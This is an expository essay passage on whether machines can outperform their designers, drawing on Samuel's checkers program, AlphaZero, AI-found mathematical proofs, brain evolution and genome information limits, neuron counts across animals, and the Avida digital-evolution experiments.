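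The program played against itself as Alpha, which changed its weights during a game, and Beta, which kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, on the assumption that its scoring system was developing badly. This procedure is close to Ashby's scheme of keeping the rules that win.

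Samuel's program also learned during each game by checking its own forecasts, because wins and losses alone could not have given it enough information. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms from 38, so finding the best set would take some 34 bits, and his first series of tests had only 28 games. The program scored the current position and later compared that score with the result of looking ahead from the position it had reached. If the two differed, it adjusted the terms that seemed responsible. About 20 of the 68 moves in an average game led to a change.

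Alpha's play was extremely poor in the first seven games. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, and that it needed only eight to ten hours of playing time. The program could look further ahead than most people, so its victories would not have met Ashby's condition. Its improvement is better evidence, because its judgement changed while its look-ahead stayed much the same.

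After 28 games, the program still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel also had to write the terms himself, because he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He admitted that he had failed to define some of the concepts experts seemed to use. In the follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that a much-improved program still could not outplay checkers masters.

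Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, used these programs against the claim that a machine cannot surpass its maker. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and pointed out that checkers programs could defeat their programmers. Samuel disagreed. In a reply that September, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction.

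The two men were partly talking about different things. Samuel's reply is about a machine's intentions, which he says are always the programmer's own or follow from them. His program fits that description, because he fixed the value of having more pieces than the opponent. He noted that reversing the sign of that value would make the program learn to lose all its pieces as well as it could. But he did not put in the weights that made it a better player than he was. His reply may be right about goals, but it does not support the maker claim, which is about capability.

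### AlphaZero

David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017 and described it in full in *Science* a year later. They gave it the rules of chess, but no human games and no advice on what makes a position good. Instead of Samuel's 16 hand-written terms, it used a neural network that took in a position and produced a probability for each legal move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the game's result, $v$.

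The network's parameters started out random, so its first judgements were worthless. Before each move in a training game, the program explored possible continuations, spending more time on the ones the network favoured and the search found promising. It then chose a move according to how often the search had tried each one, which gave a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ended, it recorded the result, $z$, as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

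$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pushes the network's initial choice of moves towards those the search favoured, and the third discourages very large parameters. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better training targets for the network.

AlphaZero learned by making many small adjustments to a single network, whereas Ashby's machine threw away whole sets of rules. AlphaZero's training took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, across 44 million games of self-play. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the world's best chess programs and far better than any human player.

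In the first published match, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. Critics objected that a fixed minute per move handicapped Stockfish. A later match of 1,000 games used time controls closer to those of a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero didn't win by calculating more than its opponent. It did calculate far more than its designers could, and in that respect it falls short of Ashby's condition. But its network had learned judgements that its designers could not have written down and that no player in history could have taught it.

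### Proofs that nobody had found

A game has fixed rules and a clear result, but skill at one game may be of little use elsewhere. Mathematics is a broader test, and success can still be judged reliably because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and in one case for more than 150 years.

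In May a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. He had asked how often the same distance can occur among $n$ points in a plane. Arranging the points in a suitable grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs at the same distance, and Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better. According to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as $n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Mathematicians then rewrote the proof to make it clearer.

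*But Dumbo could already fly?* raises a fair doubt about how much progress the result shows. A mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to reproduce it. The internal model may therefore not have been a leap forward, and OpenAI may have found an unusually easy problem by searching through many. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is also a machine, so the reproduction doesn't help the claim that a machine can't be better than its designer.

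OpenAI followed this in October with results on a far larger scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company asked one internal model to attempt about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and published 722 manuscripts. It later withdrew three that had no Lean proofs. The average solution took three hours' worth of computing. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. Another was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a human who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

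In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude and checked in Lean. According to the Romanian news report *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, the published code runs to about 17.4 million lines, and mathematicians may need years to fully understand recent proofs of this kind. Wiener anticipated something like this in 1960, when he warned that people might not understand how a machine had carried out a task until long after it had finished.

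The models still fail on some problems. Earlier in the year, OpenAI released solutions to ten other open problems, which it had found with about $2,000 worth of computing. Its researcher Noam Brown said at the time that the company had also tried other major problems without success, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

### Learning from human writing

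One might reply that these models learned from human writing, so their makers include every mathematician whose work was in the training data. This reply does not hold for chess, since AlphaZero learned without human games, but it is stronger for mathematics. Without that writing, a model would not know what a prime number was, let alone which methods had worked on similar problems.

But the writing did not contain the proofs. Mathematicians had access to the same literature for decades without finding them. The literature on the Erdős problem was even misleading, because experts believed the conjecture that the model disproved. Human mathematicians also learn from other people's writing, and some still surpass their teachers.

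These models learn by trial and error as well as by imitation. After training a model to predict text, developers usually have it attempt many problems with checkable answers and adjust its parameters to make the successful approaches more likely. In Ashby's terms, human writing has replaced the random source. It supplies far better candidates than a Geiger counter would, but a test still determines which of them are kept.

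The need for a test is a more serious limit than the origin of the candidates. Ashby hoped his amplifier would solve social problems, and suggested as a target a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Checking whether a society meets these conditions is easy, but each trial could take years and do a lot of harm, whereas AlphaZero played more than a thousand games a second. A model of the economy would make trials quick and harmless, but then the machine would learn what works in the model, not necessarily in the real economy. Where tests are slow or unreliable, selection may add little to what people already know, at least until somebody finds a better test.

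### What machines still do worse

Systems that prove famous theorems still make mistakes that would surprise a child. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

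The questions come in families of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated tries, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable under such a strict standard, since anyone who makes random slips on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The choice of questions also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

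Even so, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a larger gap with 2,876 visual questions, all of which people had already solved. The best of eight models got 65.6% right with three tries per question.

The weakness doesn't extend to every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgements about the positions of objects. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, people answered 87.2% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near a given one, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. The comparison is only approximate because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. Many of the human errors came from failing to update the scene after something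 in it had moved.

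## The evolution of the human brain from simple cells

Ashby compared his chess machine to natural selection, but natural selection has no builder or chosen goal, whereas someone has to build a chess machine and decide that it should win. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Living things meet all three, because parents pass copies of their DNA to their offspring and the copying is imperfect. Variants that lead to more offspring then become more common.

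A small advantage is enough. Suppose that there is one carrier of a variant for every 10,000 non-carriers, and that carriers have 1% more surviving offspring. In the simplest model, each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01. Carriers outnumber the rest by 10,000 to 1 after

$$\frac{\ln 10^8}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}850 \text{ generations.}$$

For an animal that breeds once a year, that is less than two thousand years. (Most new variants die out by chance while they are still rare, even useful ones, but in a large population the same mutation keeps happening.)

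Complexity can grow because each success becomes the starting point for the next. Copying errors sometimes duplicate a whole gene, and the spare copy can then change while the original keeps its old function. As with Ashby's thousand components, the search is feasible only because it goes one step at a time. But every intermediate stage has to be useful, or at least fairly harmless. Half a synapse that did nothing until the other half appeared would not spread. So if the brain evolved in this way, its parts should have been useful before brains existed.

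### From single cells to the human cortex

Choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, have no nerves, but they have much of the machinery that synapses use. The sending side of a synapse stores signalling molecules in vesicles, tiny bags of membrane that release their contents by fusing with the cell's outer surface. In *Choanoflagellates and the ancestry of neurosecretory vesicles*, Göhde, Naumann and colleagues (2021) searched 13 species, including fish, insects, sponges, choanoflagellates and fungi, for relatives of 28 proteins typical of these vesicles. About 61% of the proteins had relatives in single-celled organisms. One of them, synaptobrevin, helps vesicles fuse with the membrane. In the choanoflagellate *Salpingoeca rosetta*, 38% of its sequence matches a human version, and it gathers mainly at one end of the cell, much as vesicles gather on the sending side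 of a synapse.

The receiving side of the synapse has a similar history. Alié and Manuel (2010), in *The backbone of the post-synaptic density originated in a unicellular ancestor*, traced the core of its protein scaffold to an ancestor that animals share with choanoflagellates. *A Post-Synaptic Scaffold at the Origin of the Animal Kingdom* reports that sponges, which have no neurons, have relatives of nearly all the scaffold's proteins. They lack one family of receptors that human brains use for fast signalling. These proteins predate synapses, so they must have evolved for other uses, presumably secreting substances and responding to the cell's surroundings.

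*Five Breakthroughs* dates the first neurons to around 600 million years ago. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* dates the split between jellyfish and their relatives and most other animals to over 650 million years ago. Both branches seem to have inherited neurons from their common ancestor, so at least one of these dates must be wrong, and the age of the first neurons is uncertain by tens of millions of years.

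The simplest nervous systems today are nerve nets, meshes of neurons spread through the body without a brain. In one small specimen of the freshwater polyp *Hydra*, the inner net had only 20 neurons, each linked to its immediate neighbours. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, warn against treating such animals as living ancestors. Nerve nets have been evolving for as long as brains have, and some are more diffuse than the nervous systems they evolved from, as in the flatworm-like *Hofstenia*. Natural selection doesn't favour complexity for its own sake. Neurons use a lot of energy, and a species can lose them if a simpler arrangement works as well.

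A brain is a concentration of neurons at the front of the body that takes in sensory information and sends commands down one or more nerve cords. Fossils suggest that the first brains appeared more than 540 million years ago, according to *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* (Schuster and Hirth, 2023). *Neuroanatomy in a middle Cambrian mollisoniid* (Ortega-Hernández, Lerosey-Aubril and colleagues, 2022) describes a slightly later fossil of an early relative of spiders, with its nervous system preserved as thin films of carbon. The fossil shows nerves running from a pair of eyes, a cord along the body, and what is probably a mass of fused nerve tissue in the head.

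Biologists disagree about whether brains evolved once or several times. Schuster and Hirth searched 31 genomes for three regulatory sequences that help build the midbrain in mice and a corresponding region in flies. They found all three only in animals with brains, which they take as evidence of a single origin. But the octopus has a large brain and lacks one of the three. Faltine-Gonzalez, Havrilak and Layden (2023) found in *The brain regulatory program predates central nervous system evolution* that genes that organize brains from front to back also organize a sea anemone's nerve net. Brains could therefore have evolved several times by reusing the same genes.

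All vertebrate brains develop from a tube of tissue that divides into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. Mammals added the neocortex, a six-layered sheet that forms most of the human cortex. Zador (2019) writes in *A critique of pure learning* that the neocortex's basic organisation already existed about 100 million years ago. Similar groups of cells, called columns, repeat across the sheet, so a species can evolve a larger cortex by adding columns, without a new design.

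Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six to eight million years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that average brain volume in our lineage has since risen from about 350 millilitres to a peak of 1,499 in the late Stone Age, then shrunk somewhat. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil individuals and concluded that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead describes long periods without growth, but neither account requires a sudden leap to a new kind of brain.

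Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, or some 8 billion more, but the same cortical layers in the same proportions. Nobody has yet confirmed a type of neuron that only humans have. A change in developmental timing could account for much of the increase. Cortical neurons come from founder cells that first multiply by splitting in two, so one extra round of splitting would double the number of founders and, other things being equal, the number of neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation prolonged this growth before birth.

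Schmidt and Polleux (2022), in *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, report that human cortical neurons also have up to 40% more synapses per unit length of dendrite (the branches that receive signals) than those of chimpanzees, macaques or mice. They describe experiments suggesting that a gene normally found only in humans changes cortical circuits and improves learning when mice carry it.

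### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each position holds at most 2 bits:

$$3.1\times10^{9} \times 2 = 6.2\times10^{9} \text{ bits} \approx 0.78 \text{ gigabytes.}$$

This has to cover the whole body, not just the brain. Now imagine a list that gives the target of every synapse. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes $\log_2(8.6\times10^{10}) \approx 36$ bits, and there are about $10^{14}$ synapses, so the list needs

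$$10^{14} \times 36 = 3.6\times10^{15} \text{ bits} \approx 450{,}000 \text{ gigabytes.}$$

A list of every connection in the human brain would take over 500,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Leaving out the order of each neuron's connections, which is irrelevant, saves about 9 bits per synapse, but the list is still more than 400,000 times too long. Even the genome of the marbled lungfish, which has over 40 times as much DNA as a human, would be far too small.

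In very small nervous systems, by contrast, the genome is large enough to list every connection. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds 200 million bits, enough for two thousand such tables. The wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

A human genome can't list every connection in the brain, so it must encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it through learning. Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. More useful rules rely on chemical markers, where a growing nerve fibre connects to cells with a certain molecule on their surface. Zador also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Following this one-sentence instruction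 produces a network with millions of parameters.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an adult brain isn't limited to the genome's 0.8 gigabytes. Some of the brain's wiring follows from the genome's rules, as the digits of pi follow from a formula, but the rest depends on information from outside the genome, including random events during development and everything the person has seen and heard. *Lost in translation* argues from this gap between genome and brain that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from one person to the next.

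Zador calls the mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* and thinks it may be an advantage. Many animals can do complicated things with almost no practice. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrow. Zador describes two nested processes, in which evolution slowly improves the rules for building a brain and each animal then learns within its lifetime, starting from the brain those rules have built. Because so little information passes from one generation to the next, he suggests, the rules that survive tend to be ones that work in many situations.

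In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can specify a working network. They trained one artificial network to do a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and used a smaller one as the genome. Each unit in the larger network had a ten-digit binary label, a little like a set of chemical markers. Given the labels of two units, the smaller network produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the larger network briefly, trained the smaller one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the larger network from the smaller one, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

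The digit network had 636,010 parameters and could reach 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A "genome" of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller, built a network that got 94% right before any training. A genome of 613 parameters, 1,038 times smaller than the digit network, built one that got 79% right. When the researchers shuffled the connections, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, so the performance depended on which units connected to which. On colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its performance at about 3,500-fold compression.

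Tests gave mixed support to Zador's idea that compression favours general rules. Connections compressed on the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as well as uncompressed ones did, despite coming from 92 times fewer parameters. But a genome trained on handwritten digits made a network slightly slower to learn a task with pictures of clothes.

These compression ratios are between a hundred and several thousand, while the brain needs several hundred thousand. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks may allow much greater compression. Nobody has shown this at close to the scale of a brain. Unlike biological inheritance, the method also writes what the larger network has learned back into the genome. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*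 (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which highly compressed networks with feedback connections performed as well as ones trained directly. The experiments show that compact rules can specify useful networks, but they don't explain how evolution found the rules that build a brain.

One objection to the genome argument is that DNA does nothing by itself. A living cell has to read it, the embryo has to grow in a womb, and the person has to learn from the world. The objection is correct, and the same dependence appears in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, where a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. If the egg cell is the computer, a full account of the information in a brain has to include a description of the cell. So the genome's 0.8 gigabytes are not all the information that goes into a person.

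But most of the cell's machinery is far older than brains. Yeast also copies DNA and uses it to build proteins, and a chimpanzee's egg is very similar to a human's. The differences between human and chimpanzee brains therefore come mostly from DNA and from what people learn from one another. The environment matters a great deal, but a machine can also learn from it, through text, pictures and its own experience.

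The genome calculation weakens the replication claim, that a machine must reproduce the brain's complexity to match its capability. Nobody has to specify the brain's $10^{14}$ connections for it to grow, just as engineers don't specify the parameters of a network they train. Zador still ends close to the replication claim, arguing that human abilities are so specialised that only a machine structured like a brain could match them, just as no aeroplane can dive into the water for a fish. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Networks built quite unlike brains have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so his argument has failed for a large part of what people mean by intelligence. It may still hold for some physical skills, such as his example of stalking prey.

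### Neuron counts and intelligence

If greater complexity always brought greater capability, the animals with the most neurons would be the most intelligent. The table compares five animals that biologists often regard as clever. The cortical figure for the pilot whale, a large dolphin, comes from a 2014 count by Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, and the raven's figures come from a 2016 paper by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues. Birds have no layered cortex, so the raven's second figure is for the pallium, the corresponding part of their brain.

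| Animal | All neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Some known abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | Language, mathematics, technology |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Tool use, a sense of number, empathy |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | 37 billion | Belongs to the dolphin family, some of whose members recognise themselves in mirrors |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Hides food and deceives thieves |
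| Octopus | 0.5 billion | No cortex | Tool use, long-term memory, visual signalling |

The total number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) describes elephants as comparable in intelligence to the non-human great apes. But elephants have about nine times as many neurons as chimpanzees, whose brains have an estimated 28 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*.

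Counting only neurons in the cortex explains why elephants don't surpass humans in intelligence, but it doesn't explain pilot whales, which have 37 billion, more than twice the usual human figure. Part of the difference may come from the counting method. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* reports that estimates for the human cortex range from 16 billion to between 21 and 26 billion, depending on how researchers count. Even the highest estimate is well below the pilot whale's figure. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than they seem, since without hands they have little chance to show skill with tools, but nothing known about them suggests that they surpass humans.

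Crows and ravens pose the opposite problem, because they behave intelligently with relatively few neurons. A crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Ravens, which belong to the same family, have fewer neurons than a squirrel monkey's 3.3 billion. Their neurons are packed very densely, which shortens the connections between them and may partly explain their abilities. The octopus has fewer neurons than ravens, but almost ten times as many as a mouse and more than any other invertebrate. Lancaster takes the octopus as evidence that neuron number matters even among distant relatives.

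Neuron counts predict ability fairly well among animals whose brains share a design. Humans have more neurons than any other primate, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain otherwise follows the same proportions as other primate brains. The relation does not hold between animals with different brain designs, because a billion neurons in one arrangement may do more than ten billion in another.

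Greater abilities don't always require a larger brain, even among our close relatives. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, about the size of a great ape's. Yet it made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. People invented writing, mathematics and computers after the average human brain had begun to shrink. Their abilities grew enormously without larger brains because each generation learned from the one before.

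### The evolutionary argument for AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because natural selection, a process with no understanding, already has. Moravec compared this to flight, since birds and bats showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan several steps ahead and borrow a good part from an unrelated design. They can also test for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours it only when it leads to more offspring. Much of evolution also went into things a computer doesn't need, such as immune systems.

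The argument bears most directly on the maker claim, because a process with no intelligence produced Kasparov. A defender of the claim could reply that natural selection isn't a maker, but people can set up selection inside a computer, as experimenters do with Avida. The defender would then have to explain why natural selection can achieve something that intelligent people running the same kind of process cannot.

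In *A Neuroscientist on Why We Can Build Human-like Brains*, Mind Matters, an outlet that campaigns for human exceptionalism, dismisses a popular version of the argument as faith that intelligence "originated by accident". Mutations are accidents, but useful ones spread more than harmful ones, which would not happen if their spread were also accidental.

Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it takes such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ such planets. Either way, everyone who exists to think about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we may learn nothing about how hard it was from the mere fact that it happened on Earth. This *observation selection effect* casts doubt on the inference that engineers should find intelligence fairly easy to create,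 but not on whether intelligence is physically possible, because a single example proves that.

How much doubt depends on an unsettled problem in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The *Self-Sampling Assumption* tells you to reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so

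$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence is also evidence for a larger population. A thousand people is a hundred times as many as ten, which exactly cancels the effect of the room number, so the probability of heads goes back to one half.

The same reasoning applies to evolution. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who at first thinks intelligence is equally likely to be easy or extremely hard to evolve should conclude that it is $10^{1000}$ times as likely to be easy, because that would lead to that many times more observers like us. The evolutionary argument would then hold up under almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. The same assumption implies that anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance of infinitely many observers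 like us must be certain that they exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence doesn't favor either hypothesis, so the argument needs other evidence.

Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. We could not ask this question unless our own ancestors had evolved intelligence, but octopuses and crows did not have to evolve it for us to ask. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Learning, memory and tool use developed separately in each of these lines. Biologists call this *convergent evolution*, and it would be very unlikely if these abilities were extremely hard to evolve.

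One gap in this evidence is that all of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the neuron itself may have been a lucky accident. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems evolved only once. Lancaster now considers it likely that comb jellies evolved neurons independently, because the neurons in their nerve net merge into one continuous cell instead of meeting at synapses. If she is right, neurons are also an example of convergent evolution, and this gap is much smaller. But *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* still treats the relationship between comb jelly neurons and ours as unclear.

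Only one lineage has gone from the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee to that of a human. The step may be very hard, or it may be impossible to extend the designs of other animals' brains that far. The first species to get there may also prevent others from following. Humans took the role of dominant tool-user, and all other human species are extinct.

The timing of evolution gives a further clue. Suppose that intelligence requires $n$ steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time $t$ is then roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among the rare planets that succeed within their habitable period $T$, the fraction that finish by time $t$ is

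$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence appeared with 1.1 billion years left, $t/T$ is 0.8. About 21% of successful planets would finish that early if there were seven hard steps, compared with about one in 70,000 if there were fifty, so there were probably only a few. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

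The model doesn't rule out one or two enormously difficult steps. The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our appearance to argue that intelligence is rare, because if it usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to have appeared earlier. But if the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, AI engineers don't have to repeat them.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

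Engineers could in principle copy evolution's method instead of finding their own, by simulating the whole process on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing that would take. They started with $10^{19}$ insects alive at any time, each with the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. That gives $10^{25}$ neurons. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is

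$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c,$$

where $c$ is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, needed to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000, so the total is $10^{37}$ FLOP/s. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed kind up to ten thousand times more, which brings the total to about $10^{44}$. Shulman and Bostrom give a range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, although the cheapest models they mention, at about one operation per neuron per second, put the lower end nearer $10^{34}$.

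The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, and at that rate supercomputers would reach only $10^{31}$ FLOP/s after a century. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, a single rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail to produce it, and engineers would have to simulate a vast number of planets.

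However, most of this computation would be wasted. Evolution was not selecting insects for human-like intelligence, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A simulation that selected directly for problem-solving could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might reduce the computation by a factor of $10^5$, $10^{10}$ or $10^{25}$, and that they know of no good way to tell which. They doubt that the reduction would be enough to make the method practical.

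The figure is a rough upper bound for one very inefficient method, and AI developers have used a much more efficient one. Training uses calculus to improve all of a network's parameters at once, whereas evolution relies on random mutations whose effects take time to appear. Language models also learn from human writing, so they start with knowledge that evolved brains had already worked out.

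## Avida: complex functions evolving from simple instructions

Nobody can rerun the evolution of the brain, and biologists have to reconstruct the history of a complex organ from fossils and living relatives because most of the intermediate forms are extinct. Avida runs evolution on a much smaller scale, in self-copying computer programs, and researchers can save every ancestor and test what each mutation did. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to study how programs that at first could only reproduce evolved a function that depends on dozens of instructions working together.

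### The experiment

Each program in Avida is a loop of instructions with its own simulated processor, which can hold a few 32-digit binary numbers. Most of the 26 kinds of instruction do something elementary, such as adding two numbers, swapping them or copying a single instruction. Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of an ancestor they had written by hand. Of its 50 instructions, 15 made the program copy itself and the other 35 were blanks that did nothing.

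Copying was deliberately unreliable. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another one, and each copy of a program also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. For a program as long as the ancestor, that gives an average of

$$50 \times 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 \text{ mutations per copy.}$$

The grid had room for only 3,600 programs, so each new program replaced either its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbours. Programs that copied themselves faster therefore spread and replaced slower ones. A program's copying speed depended mainly on how much processor time it received.

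A program could earn extra processor time by reading in binary numbers and outputting the result of a logic function with all 32 digits correct. Only one of the 26 instructions, *nand*, does any logic. It gives 0 if two digits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Programs have to build the other functions by combining *nand* with instructions that move numbers around. The researchers rewarded nine functions, and multiplied a program's processor time by $2^n$ for a function that needs at least $n$ *nand* operations. The hardest was EQU, which gives 1 wherever the digits of two numbers match.

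The last column of the table shows when each function first appeared in one lineage that the researchers examined closely. It counts only the generations in which a program differed from its parent.

| Function | Gives 1 when | Fewest *nand* operations | Processor time multiplied by | First appeared at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | X and Y are not both 1 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| NOT | X is 0 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
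| OR-NOT | X is 1 or Y is 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| AND-NOT | X is 1 and Y is 0 | 3 | 8 | 42 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 | 85 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 | 56 |
| XOR | X and Y differ | 4 | 16 | after EQU |
| EQU | X and Y match | 5 | 32 | 111 |

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations under these conditions, each for about 16,000 generations. EQU evolved in 23 of them.

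### How one lineage reached EQU

The shortest EQU program that the researchers managed to write has 19 instructions. Its five *nand* operations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
a &= X \text{ nand } Y\\
b &= Y \text{ nand } a\\
c &= X \text{ nand } a\\
d &= b \text{ nand } c\\
\text{EQU} &= d \text{ nand } d
\end{aligned}
$$

If X is 1 and Y is 0, the five results are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The final 0 is correct because the digits differ. Most of the intermediate results are useful functions themselves: $a$ is NAND, $b$ is OR-NOT and $d$ is XOR. A program that can already compute some of the simpler functions therefore has many of the parts it needs for EQU.

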